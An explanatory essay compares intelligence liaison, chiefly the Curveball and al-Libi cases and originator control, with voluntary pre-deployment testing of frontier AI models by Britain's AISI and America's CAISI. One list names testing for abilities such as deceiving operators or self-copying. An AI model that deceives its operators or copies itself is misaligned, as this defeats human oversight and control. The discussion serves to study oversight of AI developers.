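# Dependence on partners in intelligence liaison and in government testing of AI models

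## What are intelligence liaison and government AI testing?

Intelligence liaison is cooperation between the intelligence services of different states, mainly through the exchange of reports. For example, an analyst in Washington may learn of a bomb plot from a German or Jordanian officer's report, based on what an informant whom no American has met told the officer. Government testing of AI models is much newer. Since 2023, several states have set up public bodies that examine frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. These models belong to the companies that build them, known as developers.

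Both activities involve access dependence, meaning that a public body cannot do its work unless the party it reports on, or receives reports from, chooses to cooperate. An intelligence agency that relies on a foreign service's informant needs that service to keep sending reports, and a government tester needs the developer to keep giving it access to its models.

### Why intelligence services rely on one another

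Most of what intelligence services exchange is secret. The Congressional Research Service's *United States Foreign Intelligence Relationships* (2019), a briefing for the US Congress, gives a useful outline of the American side using only unclassified material. American agencies have hundreds of liaison agreements with foreign services. These agreements are generally secret and are not legally binding.

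The most obvious reason to deal with a partner service, meaning a foreign service that supplies reports, is that no agency has people and antennas everywhere. After a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983, the United States determined the cause from Japanese intercepts of conversations between pilots and their ground controllers. Partners may also have language skills and local contacts that an agency lacks. In its early years, Israel's Mossad could draw on eastern European émigrés who knew people inside the Soviet Union, and it passed on information that the CIA could not collect itself.

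A partner's report can also corroborate what an agency has heard from its own sources, but only if the two reports originate with different people. Liaison also saves money by letting countries divide the work. In the Second World War, the Americans covered Japanese signals while the British covered German and Italian ones. The two countries still divide the work, so closely that readers in either capital often do not know which country produced a given report. After the Cold War, the United States went further and chose to leave parts of the world to its partners, either because it had no access there or because it did not want to pay for it.

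Intelligence services share both raw data and finished assessments. Raw data is unanalysed material, such as a recorded phone call or a handler's record of what an informant said. A finished assessment is an analyst's conclusion from several sources. Services share finished assessments more often because these reveal less about where any single item came from. They share raw data when they trust each other to protect it, or when a warning is urgent.

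This suits the supplier but is awkward for the recipient, because the details that would help a reader judge a report (who said it, how he knew, what he wanted) could also expose the source. In *Foreign Intelligence Liaison*, the intelligence scholar Jennifer Sims (2006) insisted that sharing secret assessments is different from sharing top secret sources. She wanted the rules on disclosing sources to become stricter even as the assessments circulated more widely.

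A typical report from an informant involves three parties that are easily confused. The source is the person who claims to know something. Officers of the partner service recruit him, question him and write down what he tells them. The recipient service reads what they wrote. It may have excellent reasons to trust the officers and still know almost nothing about the source. Germany was a close partner of the United States when its foreign intelligence service passed on the claims of Curveball, an Iraqi whose fabrications about weapons of mass destruction influenced the decision to invade Iraq in 2003.

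Source vetting, or asset validation, means checking who a source is, how he could know what he says, and whether he is truthful. Accurate reports alone are not enough to vet a source. In December 2009 Humam Khalil al-Balawi, a source run by Jordan's intelligence service, blew himself up at a CIA base in Khost, Afghanistan, and killed seven CIA personnel. He had been working for al-Qaeda while suggesting he could help find its leaders. The American and Jordanian governments had verified some of his earlier information, but the CIA later concluded that he "was not fully vetted".

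Under the rule of originator control, the service that supplied a piece of intelligence decides who else may see it and what they may do with it. The part of the rule that bars recipients from passing material to others is called the third-party rule. The "third party" can be another foreign service or a body that oversees the recipient at home. A recipient that doubts a report may therefore need the supplier's permission before showing it to the people best placed to test it.

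The Congressional Research Service lists seven risks in these relationships. A partner may guard shared secrets badly, spy on its ally, or gather its information by illegal or unethical means. Political upheaval may disrupt the arrangement. A partner may also manipulate what it passes on to steer the recipient's policy. The other two risks bear directly on access dependence. The recipient may take in reports from poorly vetted sources, and it may come to rely too heavily on its partner's capabilities.

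Friendly intelligence services can also manipulate their partners. In *Intelligence and International Cooperation* (2009), a memo for Congress from Harvard's Belfer Center, Eric Rosenbach and Aki Peritz warned that even these services put their own interests first and may have ulterior motives for what they present. They added that some partners collect intelligence less rigorously than the Americans do, so analysts often have to verify particular claims on their own.

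Agencies have tended to rely too heavily on partners after cutting their own intelligence collection. The United States reduced its collection in the 1970s, after the exposure of CIA abuses in domestic surveillance, and relied on SAVAK, the Shah's security service, for intelligence about Iran. The scale of the unrest that brought down the Shah in 1979 then surprised American agencies. They cut collection again in the 1990s. When Congress investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001, its intelligence committees named "excessive reliance on foreign liaison services" among the reasons the agencies had failed to develop their own sources inside al-Qaeda.

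The Congressional Research Service takes the persistence of these partnerships as a sign that American agencies think the benefits outweigh the risks. That may be true, but an agency with no other access to a country would keep working with its partner even if it thought the risks were greater.

### Who tests AI models for governments

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month it hosted the first international summit on AI safety. ChatGPT had caught ministers off guard, and in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) they gave the new body the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances. They also objected that most tests of the strongest models took place inside the companies that built them, where no government or other outsider could verify the results. Some tests also required national security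 knowledge that only governments hold. Britain therefore wanted to test the models itself, much as an intelligence service might want to vet a partner's source.

In February 2025 the government renamed the body the AI Security Institute (AISI). According to the OECD, the change broadened its mandate from model safety to include hostile uses of AI, such as cyberattacks. AISI now has more than 100 technical staff and advertises "priority access to top models" to recruits. Some of its staff have worked in intelligence, including Adam Beaumont, its interim director in May 2026, who had been a top AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

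The Biden administration announced the American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, at the British summit in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute*. Its purpose was to define the risks of AI systems and offer guidance on reducing them. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that he wanted more attention to the potential of commercial AI, although FedScoop judged that the main role had hardly changed.

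By October 2026 the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though CAISI remains the more familiar abbreviation. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Its officials have recently also had to report informally to a White House office.

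Neither government set up its tester as a regulator. British ministers wrote in the founding paper that the institute would not determine regulation, declare any system "safe" or be responsible for decisions to release a model. In the United States, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in government for testing, and lists making voluntary agreements with developers among its tasks. Another task is to guard American technologies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, so part of the centre's job is to defend the interests of the industry whose products it tests.

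### How pre-deployment testing works

Pre-deployment testing is the evaluation of a model before its developer releases it. The developer lets the testers use the unreleased model, and they set it tasks and try to break its safeguards. The UK government named four areas for the first British tests:

- how far a model could help someone commit cybercrime or acquire weapons
- harms to society, such as manipulation and bias
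- whether a system's protections withstand attack
- abilities that might lead to a loss of human control, such as deceiving operators or copying itself

Testing before release is valuable largely because the developer can fix a weakness before the public, or a criminal, has the model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way. But ministers warned at the start that evaluations might miss some of a model's abilities and could not guarantee that its safeguards worked.

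Government testers can assess some AI models without anyone's consent. In 2026, for example, CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run it. To test a model that a developer hasn't released, government testers need an agreement with the developer, and they get only the access that the agreement provides.

AISI has no legal power to compel a developer to hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that it relies on the companies' goodwill and that only legislation could change that. Oliver Ilott, then AISI's director, told a standards summit that developers submitted their models because they wanted to hear about problems, the news service MLex reported. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the institute's work with Anthropic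 and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration intended to inform governments about AI's risks and help the companies strengthen their systems.

In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body, called for a regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has defended the voluntary system without ruling out a law.

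American testing before release is voluntary as well. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that CAISI has a role in the administration's framework for this testing. The White House finalised a voluntary framework in August 2026 but had not published it by the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A draft from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish a testing centre at NIST by statute, under another name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

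### An analogy to test

No one appears to have directly compared intelligence liaison with government AI testing in print, but two recent pieces come close. Uppsala University (2026), writing about Sweden's position, observes that Europe gets its strongest cyber capability from a private company, under a licence that a foreign government issued and can revoke at will. This is access dependence at the level of a whole country. Granados Hernández, in *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, reports that AISI's partnership with the US government builds on Britain's membership of the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing group of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. She discusses the tie between two governments but not the tie between a tester and a company.

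So the comparison is an analogy, and it may fail. A partner service usually reports on somebody else, whereas a developer supplies the model being tested. The tester can also question the model, while most recipients of intelligence can't question a partner's informant. Whether the analogy holds despite these differences depends on three questions.

An intelligence agency may never meet the source of the information a partner gives it, which can limit how well it can check that information. AISI's researchers can use the models, but The Star reported that they do not receive information about how developers train them.

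Originator control limits what an agency may do with a partner's report, and a developer's terms may limit what a tester can examine or publish.

Chill occurs when a recipient withholds or softens criticism for fear of losing access, without being ordered to. It is the hardest of the three to establish, because unwritten criticism leaves little trace, and a mild report may mean only that the testers found little wrong.

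## What happens when an agency cannot examine its partner's source?

Curveball is the best-documented case of an agency relying on a source it could not question, because two American inquiries examined the files on him after the invasion of Iraq. The Senate Intelligence Committee published its findings in *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). The Silberman-Robb Commission, which President Bush appointed, gave the fullest account of what happened inside American intelligence in *Case Study: Iraq* (2005), a chapter of its report. The commission interviewed neither Curveball nor his German handlers. The German side comes mainly from *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'* (2005), for which Los Angeles Times reporters spoke to five senior officials of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service.

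### An asylum seeker's story

Rafid Ahmed Alwan, a Baghdad-born chemical engineer in his late twenties, flew to Munich in November 1999 and applied for asylum. He told immigration officials that he had embezzled government money and faced prison at home, and they sent him to a refugee centre near Nuremberg. Bob Drogin, a Los Angeles Times reporter, told Harper's in *Six Questions for Bob Drogin on Curveball and the Iraq War* (2007) that after a month or so someone noticed from Alwan's paperwork that he had worked on an Iraqi military programme, and pulled him out of the queue. Alwan then changed his story. He said he had led a team that fitted out lorries to make biological weapons, and he named six sites where Iraq might be hiding them.

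BND officers questioned Curveball from January 2000 to September 2001, assisted by chemists and biologists. They would not let the Americans question him, saying that he hated Americans and spoke no English. Hans Kundnani (2011), drawing on Drogin's book about the case, gives two less flattering reasons. Curveball had said that Iraq was using German-made equipment, which alarmed officials who remembered earlier scandals over German firms and chemical weapons, and his handler resented American intelligence. The refusal was not unusual, though. A former CIA operations officer told the Los Angeles Times that the CIA would never have let the Germans see one of its own sources.

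According to the BND officials, Curveball had claimed much less than Washington later attributed to him. He had tested equipment, did not know which microbes it would grow, and never saw anyone produce a weapon. He had visited only one of the sites, Djerf al-Nadaf near Baghdad, and knew about the others second-hand. The officials had an obvious interest in saying this in 2005, and outsiders cannot easily check it. Prados (2007) notes in *The Record on Curveball* that the BND refused to give even the CIA the original interview transcripts.

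### What each handover removed

The first problem was the loss of Curveball's exact words. He spoke Arabic and some English, and later mixed in the German he was learning. BND officers summarised his statements in German. In Munich, a team from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, translated these summaries into English and summarised them again. CIA artists then made detailed drawings of the lorries from Curveball's crude sketches. A CIA weapons analyst told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the translation had led to misunderstandings.

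The British, who also received the BND's reports, missed the more important fact that Curveball had spoken only of lorries that made a liquid slurry, which was unsuitable for bombs or warheads. Robin Butler, who led the British inquiry into prewar intelligence, told the Los Angeles Times that the BND's incomplete reporting had misled British officials into assuming that the lorries could produce weapons-grade agents such as anthrax spores.

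Defense HUMINT, the DIA's human intelligence branch, circulated almost 100 of the source's reports between January 2000 and September 2001 without trying to find out whether he was telling the truth. One of its officials told the Silberman-Robb Commission that the branch was just a "conduit". The branch considered a source validated if analysts found his information credible. The commission called this a major failure. Analysts can judge whether a story is consistent and technically possible, but operations officers have to vet the man himself, including what he wants and whether anyone controls him.

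DIA weapons analysts wrote an evaluation that complained of inconsistencies in the reports. The officer responsible for collecting the reports could not tell Senate staff whether anyone had raised these concerns, and did not remember the evaluation.

That left the analysts at WINPAC, the CIA's centre for weapons analysis, who found the story plausible. It was detailed, the designs looked workable, and UN inspectors had found Iraqi notes from the mid-1990s about mobile fermentation. Satellite photographs showed buildings where Curveball had said they would be. But this did not show that he had been inside a weapons programme, and the photographs showed no mobile plants.

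WINPAC's analysts also knew of several reasons for doubt:

- In May 2000 the BND let a Pentagon specialist on loan to the CIA take blood from Curveball, to see whether he had been exposed to germs in an accident he had described. The test settled nothing, but the visitor noticed a terrible hangover and excellent English.
- In early 2001 the CIA heard that the BND considered Curveball "out of control" and could not find him.
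- Two foreign services pointed out in 2001 that satellite images of Djerf al-Nadaf showed a wall across the route that his lorries supposedly took.
- In April 2002 British intelligence told the CIA that parts of his behaviour were typical of fabricators, although it was inclined to believe much of what he said and continued officially to back his reporting.

The analysts explained the wall away by suggesting it might be a temporary structure, put up to fool satellites. The CIA did not share its messages about Curveball's behaviour with analysts outside the agency, and a State Department analyst told the Senate committee he had not known that the American visitor was worried about Curveball's drinking.

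Meanwhile the written assessments became firmer. Curveball had largely stopped cooperating in 2001, after Germany granted him asylum, so new information from him cannot explain the change. The two inquiries and the Los Angeles Times record the wording:

| Date | Document | What readers learned |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | Joint assessment by the agencies | They "cannot confirm" that Iraq has produced biological agents, but "credible reporting from a single source" suggests it has |
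| October 2001 | WINPAC report | Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents |
| October 2002 | National Intelligence Estimate | Iraq "has" biological weapons, and has mobile plants according to "multiple" sources |
| February 2003 | Colin Powell's UN speech | An "eyewitness" has described the plants, and the sources are "solid" |

A National Intelligence Estimate is the authoritative joint judgement of the American agencies. This one reached Congress days before the vote to authorise force. The agencies held their view of Iraq's biological weapons with "high confidence", and the reference to "multiple" sources on the mobile plants made the evidence look much broader than it was. Curveball had supplied about 100 reports on the subject, and the other sources had supplied one each.

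Another asylum seeker supplied one of those reports and later retracted it. A second came from a man whom the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group opposed to Saddam Hussein, had brought to the DIA. He described mobile research laboratories but not production. The DIA had warned in May 2002 that he was a fabricator, but it did not recall his report or attach the warning to it (a problem it has since tried to fix), so analysts had to remember the warning. His claim went into both the estimate and Powell's speech.

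The estimate also described Curveball as "credible". The analysts apparently meant that his account was technically plausible, but the commission pointed out that a lay reader would take the word to mean that he was generally reliable. The estimate did not mention that American agencies had never gained direct access to him, or that the Germans found him hard to handle. A State Department analyst told Senate staff that, without Curveball, one could honestly have written only that Iraq had a motive for a mobile programme and was trying to buy parts for one.

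Curveball's reporting also distorted assessments of subjects he had never discussed. One analyst said that much of the agencies' confidence about Iraq's chemical weapons rested on their confidence about its biological ones, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* (2005).

Powell, then secretary of state, told the Security Council on 5 February 2003 that an eyewitness had been at the site when an accident killed 12 technicians. The BND official who supervised the case told the Los Angeles Times that Curveball had only heard rumours of the accident. The Silberman-Robb Commission, working from American files, recorded that Curveball claimed to have been present. The rumour may have been turned into an eyewitness account as reports passed from Munich to Washington, or the Germans may have played down his claim afterwards, but it is hard to tell which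 without the transcripts.

### Who warned whom

By autumn 2002 the CIA wanted to question Curveball directly. Tyler Drumheller, who ran its European operations, raised this over lunch with the BND's representative in Washington. Drumheller told the commission that the German called Curveball crazy, said he had suffered a nervous breakdown, and worried that he was a fabricator. According to Drumheller, the German added that his service would deny this in public to avoid embarrassment. Drumheller said he passed the warning to the office of the CIA's head of operations, to his own staff and to WINPAC. But he thought it was "no big deal" at the time, because he assumed there was other evidence that Iraq had biological weapons.

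George Tenet, then director of the CIA, wrote in his memoir that the German representative, when asked years later, denied having called Curveball a fabricator. As Prados recounts, the representative recalled saying only that Curveball was a single source whose information nobody could verify. Even that should have alarmed anyone who knew how much depended on Curveball, but Drumheller did not know.

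In December, Drumheller's subordinate Margaret Henoch confronted WINPAC's leading analyst on the case at a meeting called by an aide to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director. Henoch argued that nobody had vetted Curveball and that his reporting had become less helpful once he had his residence papers. The analyst replied that Curveball's information was detailed, technically accurate and corroborated by another source. A participant told the Los Angeles Times that the analyst said she had confirmed many of his details on the internet, and that Henoch retorted that Curveball had got them there too.

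The analyst won. McLaughlin's aide wrote a summary stating that the agencies had judged Curveball credible "after an exhaustive review". He didn't mention until the questions and answers further down that the Germans might be downgrading their own view of Curveball.

Henoch says she then took her doubts to James Pavitt, the head of operations, who told her that judging Curveball was the analysts' job. Pavitt told the commission he did not recall the meeting but would have agreed with that answer. So operations managers at both the DIA and the CIA left the decision to analysts, who were assessing Curveball's story more than Curveball himself.

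The BND again refused access on 20 December. Under originator control, the Americans needed its permission to use the information publicly, and it gave that permission on the condition that they protect the source. Around this time the BND's president, August Hanning, wrote to Tenet. According to The Local, former BND officials say that they repeatedly warned the CIA not to take Curveball's claims as fact and that Hanning put his concerns in a letter. Prados describes what is apparently the same letter, and says it dealt with Curveball's refusal to go public and the ban on American access. Tenet says he never saw the letter and had "simply been told" that the Germans had cleared the material.

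Tenet's account suggests that permission to use the claim reassured the CIA, even though permission is not endorsement. The Americans reassured the Germans in turn. BND officials told the Los Angeles Times that their American colleagues kept saying there were three or four other sources. When the BND supervisor watched Powell speak, he assumed Washington had much more evidence.

In late January 2003 the CIA's station in Germany reported that the BND had been unable to verify Curveball's information. Henoch also wrote, in a draft message for McLaughlin's aide, that the Germans could not vouch for it. Drumheller says he then told McLaughlin in person that Curveball might be a fabricator, and that McLaughlin answered, "Oh my! I hope that's not true."

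McLaughlin told the commission that he didn't remember such a meeting, that his calendar showed none, and that he would never have let Powell use the material if anyone had raised such doubts. He has also asked why officers who were so worried passed up so many chances to warn him. Henoch and Pavitt remembered Drumheller describing the exchange soon afterwards, which supports Drumheller's account, although they heard it from him.

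A similar dispute concerns a telephone call on the night before Powell's speech. Drumheller says he told Tenet that the German reporting had problems and that Tenet, exhausted, answered "yeah, yeah". Tenet says he called only to get a phone number and that they did not discuss Curveball.

The Silberman-Robb Commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard doubts in some form, but less sure that he had heard them in full. It found no evidence that the CIA's leaders had passed them to Powell. It also noted that the criticism grew less pointed when officers put it in writing and as it rose through the CIA. For example, in the messages it quotes from these months, officers wrote that the Germans could not verify the information and that Curveball might have been "embellishing, a bit". The word "fabricator" comes from what people remembered saying aloud. Drumheller may therefore have given a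 warning that he thought was clear but that McLaughlin took as a routine complaint about a difficult source.

The German side has had less scrutiny. When the Bundestag's intelligence oversight committee took up the affair in 2008, committee member Max Stadler told DW in *Curveball Affair* that the committee would hear a government report but no witness testimony.

### Would access have been enough?

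In March 2004, a year after the invasion, the BND finally let the CIA question Curveball about biological weapons. A CIA officer who spoke fluent German showed him satellite pictures of the wall at Djerf al-Nadaf and went through the contradictions in his account. Curveball mumbled, suggested that someone had doctored a photograph, and eventually stopped answering. He did not confess, but the CIA concluded in *Results of Direct CIA Contact with BND Source "Curveball"*, a memo declassified in 2017, that he had invented his access to the programme and that his manner strongly suggested a well-rehearsed story. By May the CIA and DIA had withdrawn all his reports.

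This is good evidence that the refusal mattered. The German government opposed the war, but Kundnani argues that it made the war slightly more likely by keeping the Americans from seeing for themselves how weak Curveball's claims were. In 2011 Curveball told the Guardian that he had lied to help bring down Saddam Hussein. The CIA had suspected that his motive was to get permanent asylum.

However, the officer who questioned Curveball in 2004 had information that nobody had in 2000. Investigators in Baghdad had learned that Curveball's employer fired him in 1995, the year he claimed to have started on the lorries. Travel records showed that he was outside Iraq when the accident supposedly happened in 1998. An American interviewer before the war would have had neither fact, but by 2001 he could have asked about the wall.

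Meeting Curveball did not lead BND officers to reject his story either. They questioned him for some 20 months without formally disowning his reports, and the BND went on paying him until 2008. Hussein Kamil, the son-in-law who had run Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes, had told the BND after defecting in 1995 that nothing was left, according to The American Prospect's account of a series in *Der Spiegel*. The one American who met Curveball before the war became suspicious, but that changed nothing.

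The day before Powell's speech, this American e-mailed his worries to his supervisor, who replied that "this war is going to happen regardless" of what Curveball had said. The supervisor later told Senate investigators that he was only giving his own view that war was inevitable. The Silberman-Robb Commission found no evidence that political pressure had altered the analysts' judgements. Kundnani thinks the main problem was that parts of the Bush administration wanted to invade whatever the evidence showed. Both could be right, since officials determined on war may not have needed to pressure analysts who already believed Iraq had the weapons.

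The commission put most of the blame on the Americans. It accepted that the lack of access made Curveball harder to judge, but pointed out that CIA operations officers routinely try to assess sources they cannot meet. It found that:

- Defense HUMINT should have tried to validate him;
- the analysts should have treated his reports more sceptically and passed on their doubts in the estimate;
- the CIA's leaders should have investigated him more aggressively and pushed harder to see him, "even at the cost of significant inter-liaison capital".

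The commission did not think better management alone would have prevented the error. Iraq had hidden a large weapons programme from American intelligence before the 1991 Gulf War, and analysts were determined not to miss another. They treated years of failed searches as a sign that the lorries were well hidden. They did not apply a high standard to a source who confirmed what they already believed.

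Bush's commission was always likely to find fault mainly on the American side, because he had charged it with explaining American mistakes and it did not interview the Germans. But the agencies' own paper of December 2000 supports its conclusion. American analysts had no more access to Curveball then than in October 2002, yet they told their readers that the claim came from one source and that they could not confirm it. The BND's refusal helps to explain why the lie survived for so long, but it did not stop the agencies from repeating that warning in October 2002.

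### A claim that analysts doubted from the start

By contrast, the Americans were the first to hold Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi, a Libyan who had trained fighters for al-Qaeda. After his capture in Pakistan in 2001, they held him and then handed him to Egypt, whose name censors blacked out in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Postwar Findings About Iraq's WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* (2006). In early 2002, the CIA reported al-Libi's claim that Iraq had trained two al-Qaeda associates in chemical or biological weapons.

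DIA analysts distrusted the claim at once. In a summary dated 22 February 2002, they noted that al-Libi could not say which Iraqis had taken part, what materials they had used or where the training had happened. They judged that he was probably misleading his questioners on purpose and might be describing scenarios he knew would hold their interest. They also doubted that Saddam Hussein would help a group he could not control. In July they added that al-Libi's information was second-hand.

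They saw all of this without questioning al-Libi, by comparing his report with what he could have known and with what they knew about Iraq. Defense HUMINT, part of the same agency, had declined even to try to vet Curveball.

The CIA became more careful over time in its papers on al-Libi. In June 2002 its analysts wrote that Iraq had "provided" the training, and left out the qualification that al-Libi did not know the results. They restored it in September. By January 2003 they wrote only that Iraq had "agreed to provide" training, and added that al-Libi was in no position to know whether any had taken place.

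Officials' public statements did not reflect this caution. Eight months after the DIA's first warning, Bush told Americans that Iraq had trained al-Qaeda members in "poisons and deadly gases", according to the Los Angeles Times column *Lying with intelligence* (2005). On 11 February 2003, about two weeks after the more careful CIA paper, Tenet testified that Iraq had provided training in poisons and gases to two al-Qaeda associates. The Senate Intelligence Committee asked the CIA for the basis of his statement but had received no answer when it published its report. Powell had used al-Libi's claim at the UN the week before Tenet testified. Nobody had told Powell of the DIA's doubts, according to a passage from Jane Mayer's book *The Dark Side* quoted by 911plus.

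Al-Libi retracted the story in January 2004. He told the CIA that he had started inventing things in American custody, after his questioners threatened to send him abroad. The foreign interrogators then asked about al-Qaeda's links with Iraq, which he said he knew nothing about. They shut him in a box about 50 centimetres square for some 17 hours and then beat him, until he made up a story about three men going to Iraq to learn about nuclear weapons. He used the names of real people so that he could remember the details.

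This is al-Libi's own account, and the Washington Examiner, in *Understanding al-Libi*, objects that torture explains only half of what he did. The DIA's analysts had not based their objections on his treatment, so those objections stand whether or not his account is right. In February 2004, eleven months after the invasion, the CIA reissued its reports to reflect his retraction.

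## What do agencies accept, or leave unsaid, to keep a partner?

When Germany's foreign intelligence service allowed the Americans to use Curveball's claims in public, it attached conditions, and the CIA accepted them. Intelligence services accept conditions like these every day and usually lose little by it. But the fear of losing a partner's reports can also keep them from asking questions or putting criticism in writing.

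### How originator control works

An agency that supplies a report marks it with conditions on its use. Only Americans may read a US report marked NOFORN ("not releasable to foreign nationals"). REL TO, followed by a list of countries, lets officials of those countries read the report. ORCON ("originator controlled") means readers must ask the agency that wrote the report before passing it on or copying from it into their own papers.

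The supplier may agree, refuse, or offer a version without the details that point to a source. British agencies also seek separate permission to act on a report, which they call "action on", because an arrest, like a leak, can expose a source. An arrest can also disrupt a partner's plans. In 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service, Britain's GCHQ gave the Americans intercepted messages about an al-Qaeda plan to bomb airliners. The CIA later shared the information with Pakistan's intelligence service, which caught the lead planner. His arrest forced British police, who were still gathering evidence, to round up the suspects in Britain earlier than they had wanted.

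American agencies apply the same rule to each other. Each has disclosure officers who approve or refuse requests to release its intelligence to foreigners. If a report contains another agency's marked material, they must also ask that agency's officers, and the Director of National Intelligence settles disputes. Under the written policy, the United States shares intelligence when it expects an identifiable benefit, for a specific purpose and generally for a limited time.

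No court enforces these conditions between states. A supplier whose partner breaks them can complain or send less, and sometimes it sends less before anything has gone wrong. Byman (2025) recounts in *U.S. Intelligence Sharing* that during the Second World War, Britain and the United States thought Australia's security so lax that they kept signals intelligence from much of the Australian cabinet. More recently, the American ambassador in Berlin reportedly warned that if Germany bought 5G equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, the United States might have to share less with it.

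Byman, who interviewed more than 35 current and former officials and other experts, found that American officers face harsh penalties for mistakes in sharing intelligence. So they tend to mark reports NOFORN (not releasable to foreign nationals) even when the contents would not reveal a sensitive source. Allies complain about this in private, but an ally that wants better treatment has to persuade the same officers that it can keep a secret.

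### Seven paragraphs about Binyam Mohamed

Britain's courts had to decide how much weight originator control deserved when Binyam Mohamed, an Ethiopian-born British resident, sued the government. Pakistani authorities had arrested him in Karachi in April 2002 as a terrorism suspect, and an officer of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had questioned him there. Mohamed said the Americans then flew him to Morocco, where interrogators tortured him for about 18 months. By 2008 he was at Guantánamo Bay, facing charges before an American military commission.

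His lawyers asked the High Court in London to order the government to hand over documents that might show he had confessed under torture. They relied on *Norwich Pharmacal*, a commercial case from the 1970s in which the House of Lords held that someone who gets mixed up in another person's wrongdoing, even innocently, may have to give the victim information about it.

The High Court ruled in Mohamed's favour on 21 August 2008. Its judgment contained seven short paragraphs summarising what the Americans had told British intelligence about his treatment. At the request of the Foreign Secretary, David Miliband, the judges left these out of the published version. The argument over whether to put them back lasted 18 months.

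Miliband objected that publishing the paragraphs would infringe the "control principle", the British courts' name for originator control, as the Court of Appeal's *The Queen on the application of Binyam Mohamed* (2010) summarises his case. The information belonged to the Americans, who had not agreed to its release. If a British court released it anyway, Washington might reconsider how much it shared, and Britain might miss a warning of an attack. This argument did not depend on the contents being dangerous, and the paragraphs identified no agent or secret source.

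In February 2009 the High Court reluctantly accepted this because it believed the Americans had threatened to share less intelligence. Miliband then told Parliament that the Americans had made no threat and had only restated the principle. Mohamed's lawyers and several news organisations asked the judges to reconsider. In October the judges concluded that the risk to national security was not serious and reversed their decision. The government appealed.

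While the government's appeal was pending, Gladys Kessler, a federal judge in Washington, undermined it by accepting Mohamed's account of his torture and describing it in a public judgment. She was hearing the case of another Guantánamo prisoner, whom Mohamed had named under interrogation. On 10 February 2010 the Court of Appeal ruled against the government, and the Foreign Office published the seven paragraphs.

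The paragraphs confirmed that the Americans had deprived Mohamed of sleep and played on his fear that he might "disappear", according to Global Issues' *The Seven Paragraphs that Shook US-UK Ties* (2010). Anyone who read the reports sent to MI5, according to the paragraphs, would also have understood how his captors were treating him and how it was affecting him. The material that the government had fought to keep secret was therefore embarrassing to MI5 as well as to the CIA. This gave the government a second reason to want the paragraphs withheld, though it does not prove that Miliband's fear was a pretext.

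In a statement carried by Common Dreams' *Binyam Mohamed Torture Evidence Must Be Revealed, Judges Rule* (2010), the British government accepted publication of the paragraphs "in the light of disclosures in the US court" and said that the judgment upheld the control principle. The judges had agreed that the principle was integral to intelligence sharing, but they had decided for themselves whether it should prevail. An American officer considering what to send to London could no longer assume that the CIA would decide whether it was disclosed.

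The government also objected to the judges' own criticism of MI5. It protested that a paragraph drafted by Lord Neuberger, one of the three appeal judges, was unfair and implied that MI5 disregarded human rights, and he amended it. The BBC's *MI5* (2010) reported that the court took the very unusual step of publishing the original later that month, so this attempt to soften criticism, unlike chill, left a record.

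### Did the Americans share less?

The White House called the ruling disappointing and said it would complicate intelligence sharing. But Global Issues reported that US officials played down claims of damage. British ministers were gloomier. In 2012 Kenneth Clarke, then justice secretary, said he was sure that the Americans had become nervous and begun to cut back on sharing. He was arguing for a change in the law at the time, and ministers gave no example that outsiders could check.

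Clarke may have been right but unable to prove it, because a service cannot count the reports its partner decided not to send. The ruling was also an imperfect test of the American warning. Kessler had already made much of the story public, so the Court of Appeal's breach of confidence was mild. Publishing a fresh American secret might have provoked a much stronger reaction.

Whatever Washington did, Britain changed its law because it feared losing American intelligence reports. The Justice and Security Act 2013 bars courts from ordering disclosure of intelligence material in claims like Mohamed's. It also lets judges in other civil cases consider sensitive evidence in closed hearings, without the claimant or his own lawyers.

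### Iran before the revolution

British ministers said openly what they feared losing. American officials in the Shah's Iran also had much to lose, but they left far less evidence of what they thought about it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Shah let the United States run two listening sites in northern Iran in return for large amounts of military aid. The sites could pick up the signals that Soviet missiles sent back during test flights from Tyuratam, in Soviet Kazakhstan.

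According to *Intelligence Reporting on the Iranian Revolution* (Byrne, 2019), Washington gave in for some time to the Shah's demand that American intelligence have no contact with his opponents. He apparently remembered that the CIA had helped to organise the 1953 coup that restored him to power, and did not want the Americans to form similar ties with his opponents.

In November 1976, American reviewers of reporting from Iran wrote that it was "a politically difficult and sensitive matter" for embassy officials to meet known opponents of the Shah. They also wrote that the embassy should have the widest possible range of contacts, but did not explain how to reconcile the two.

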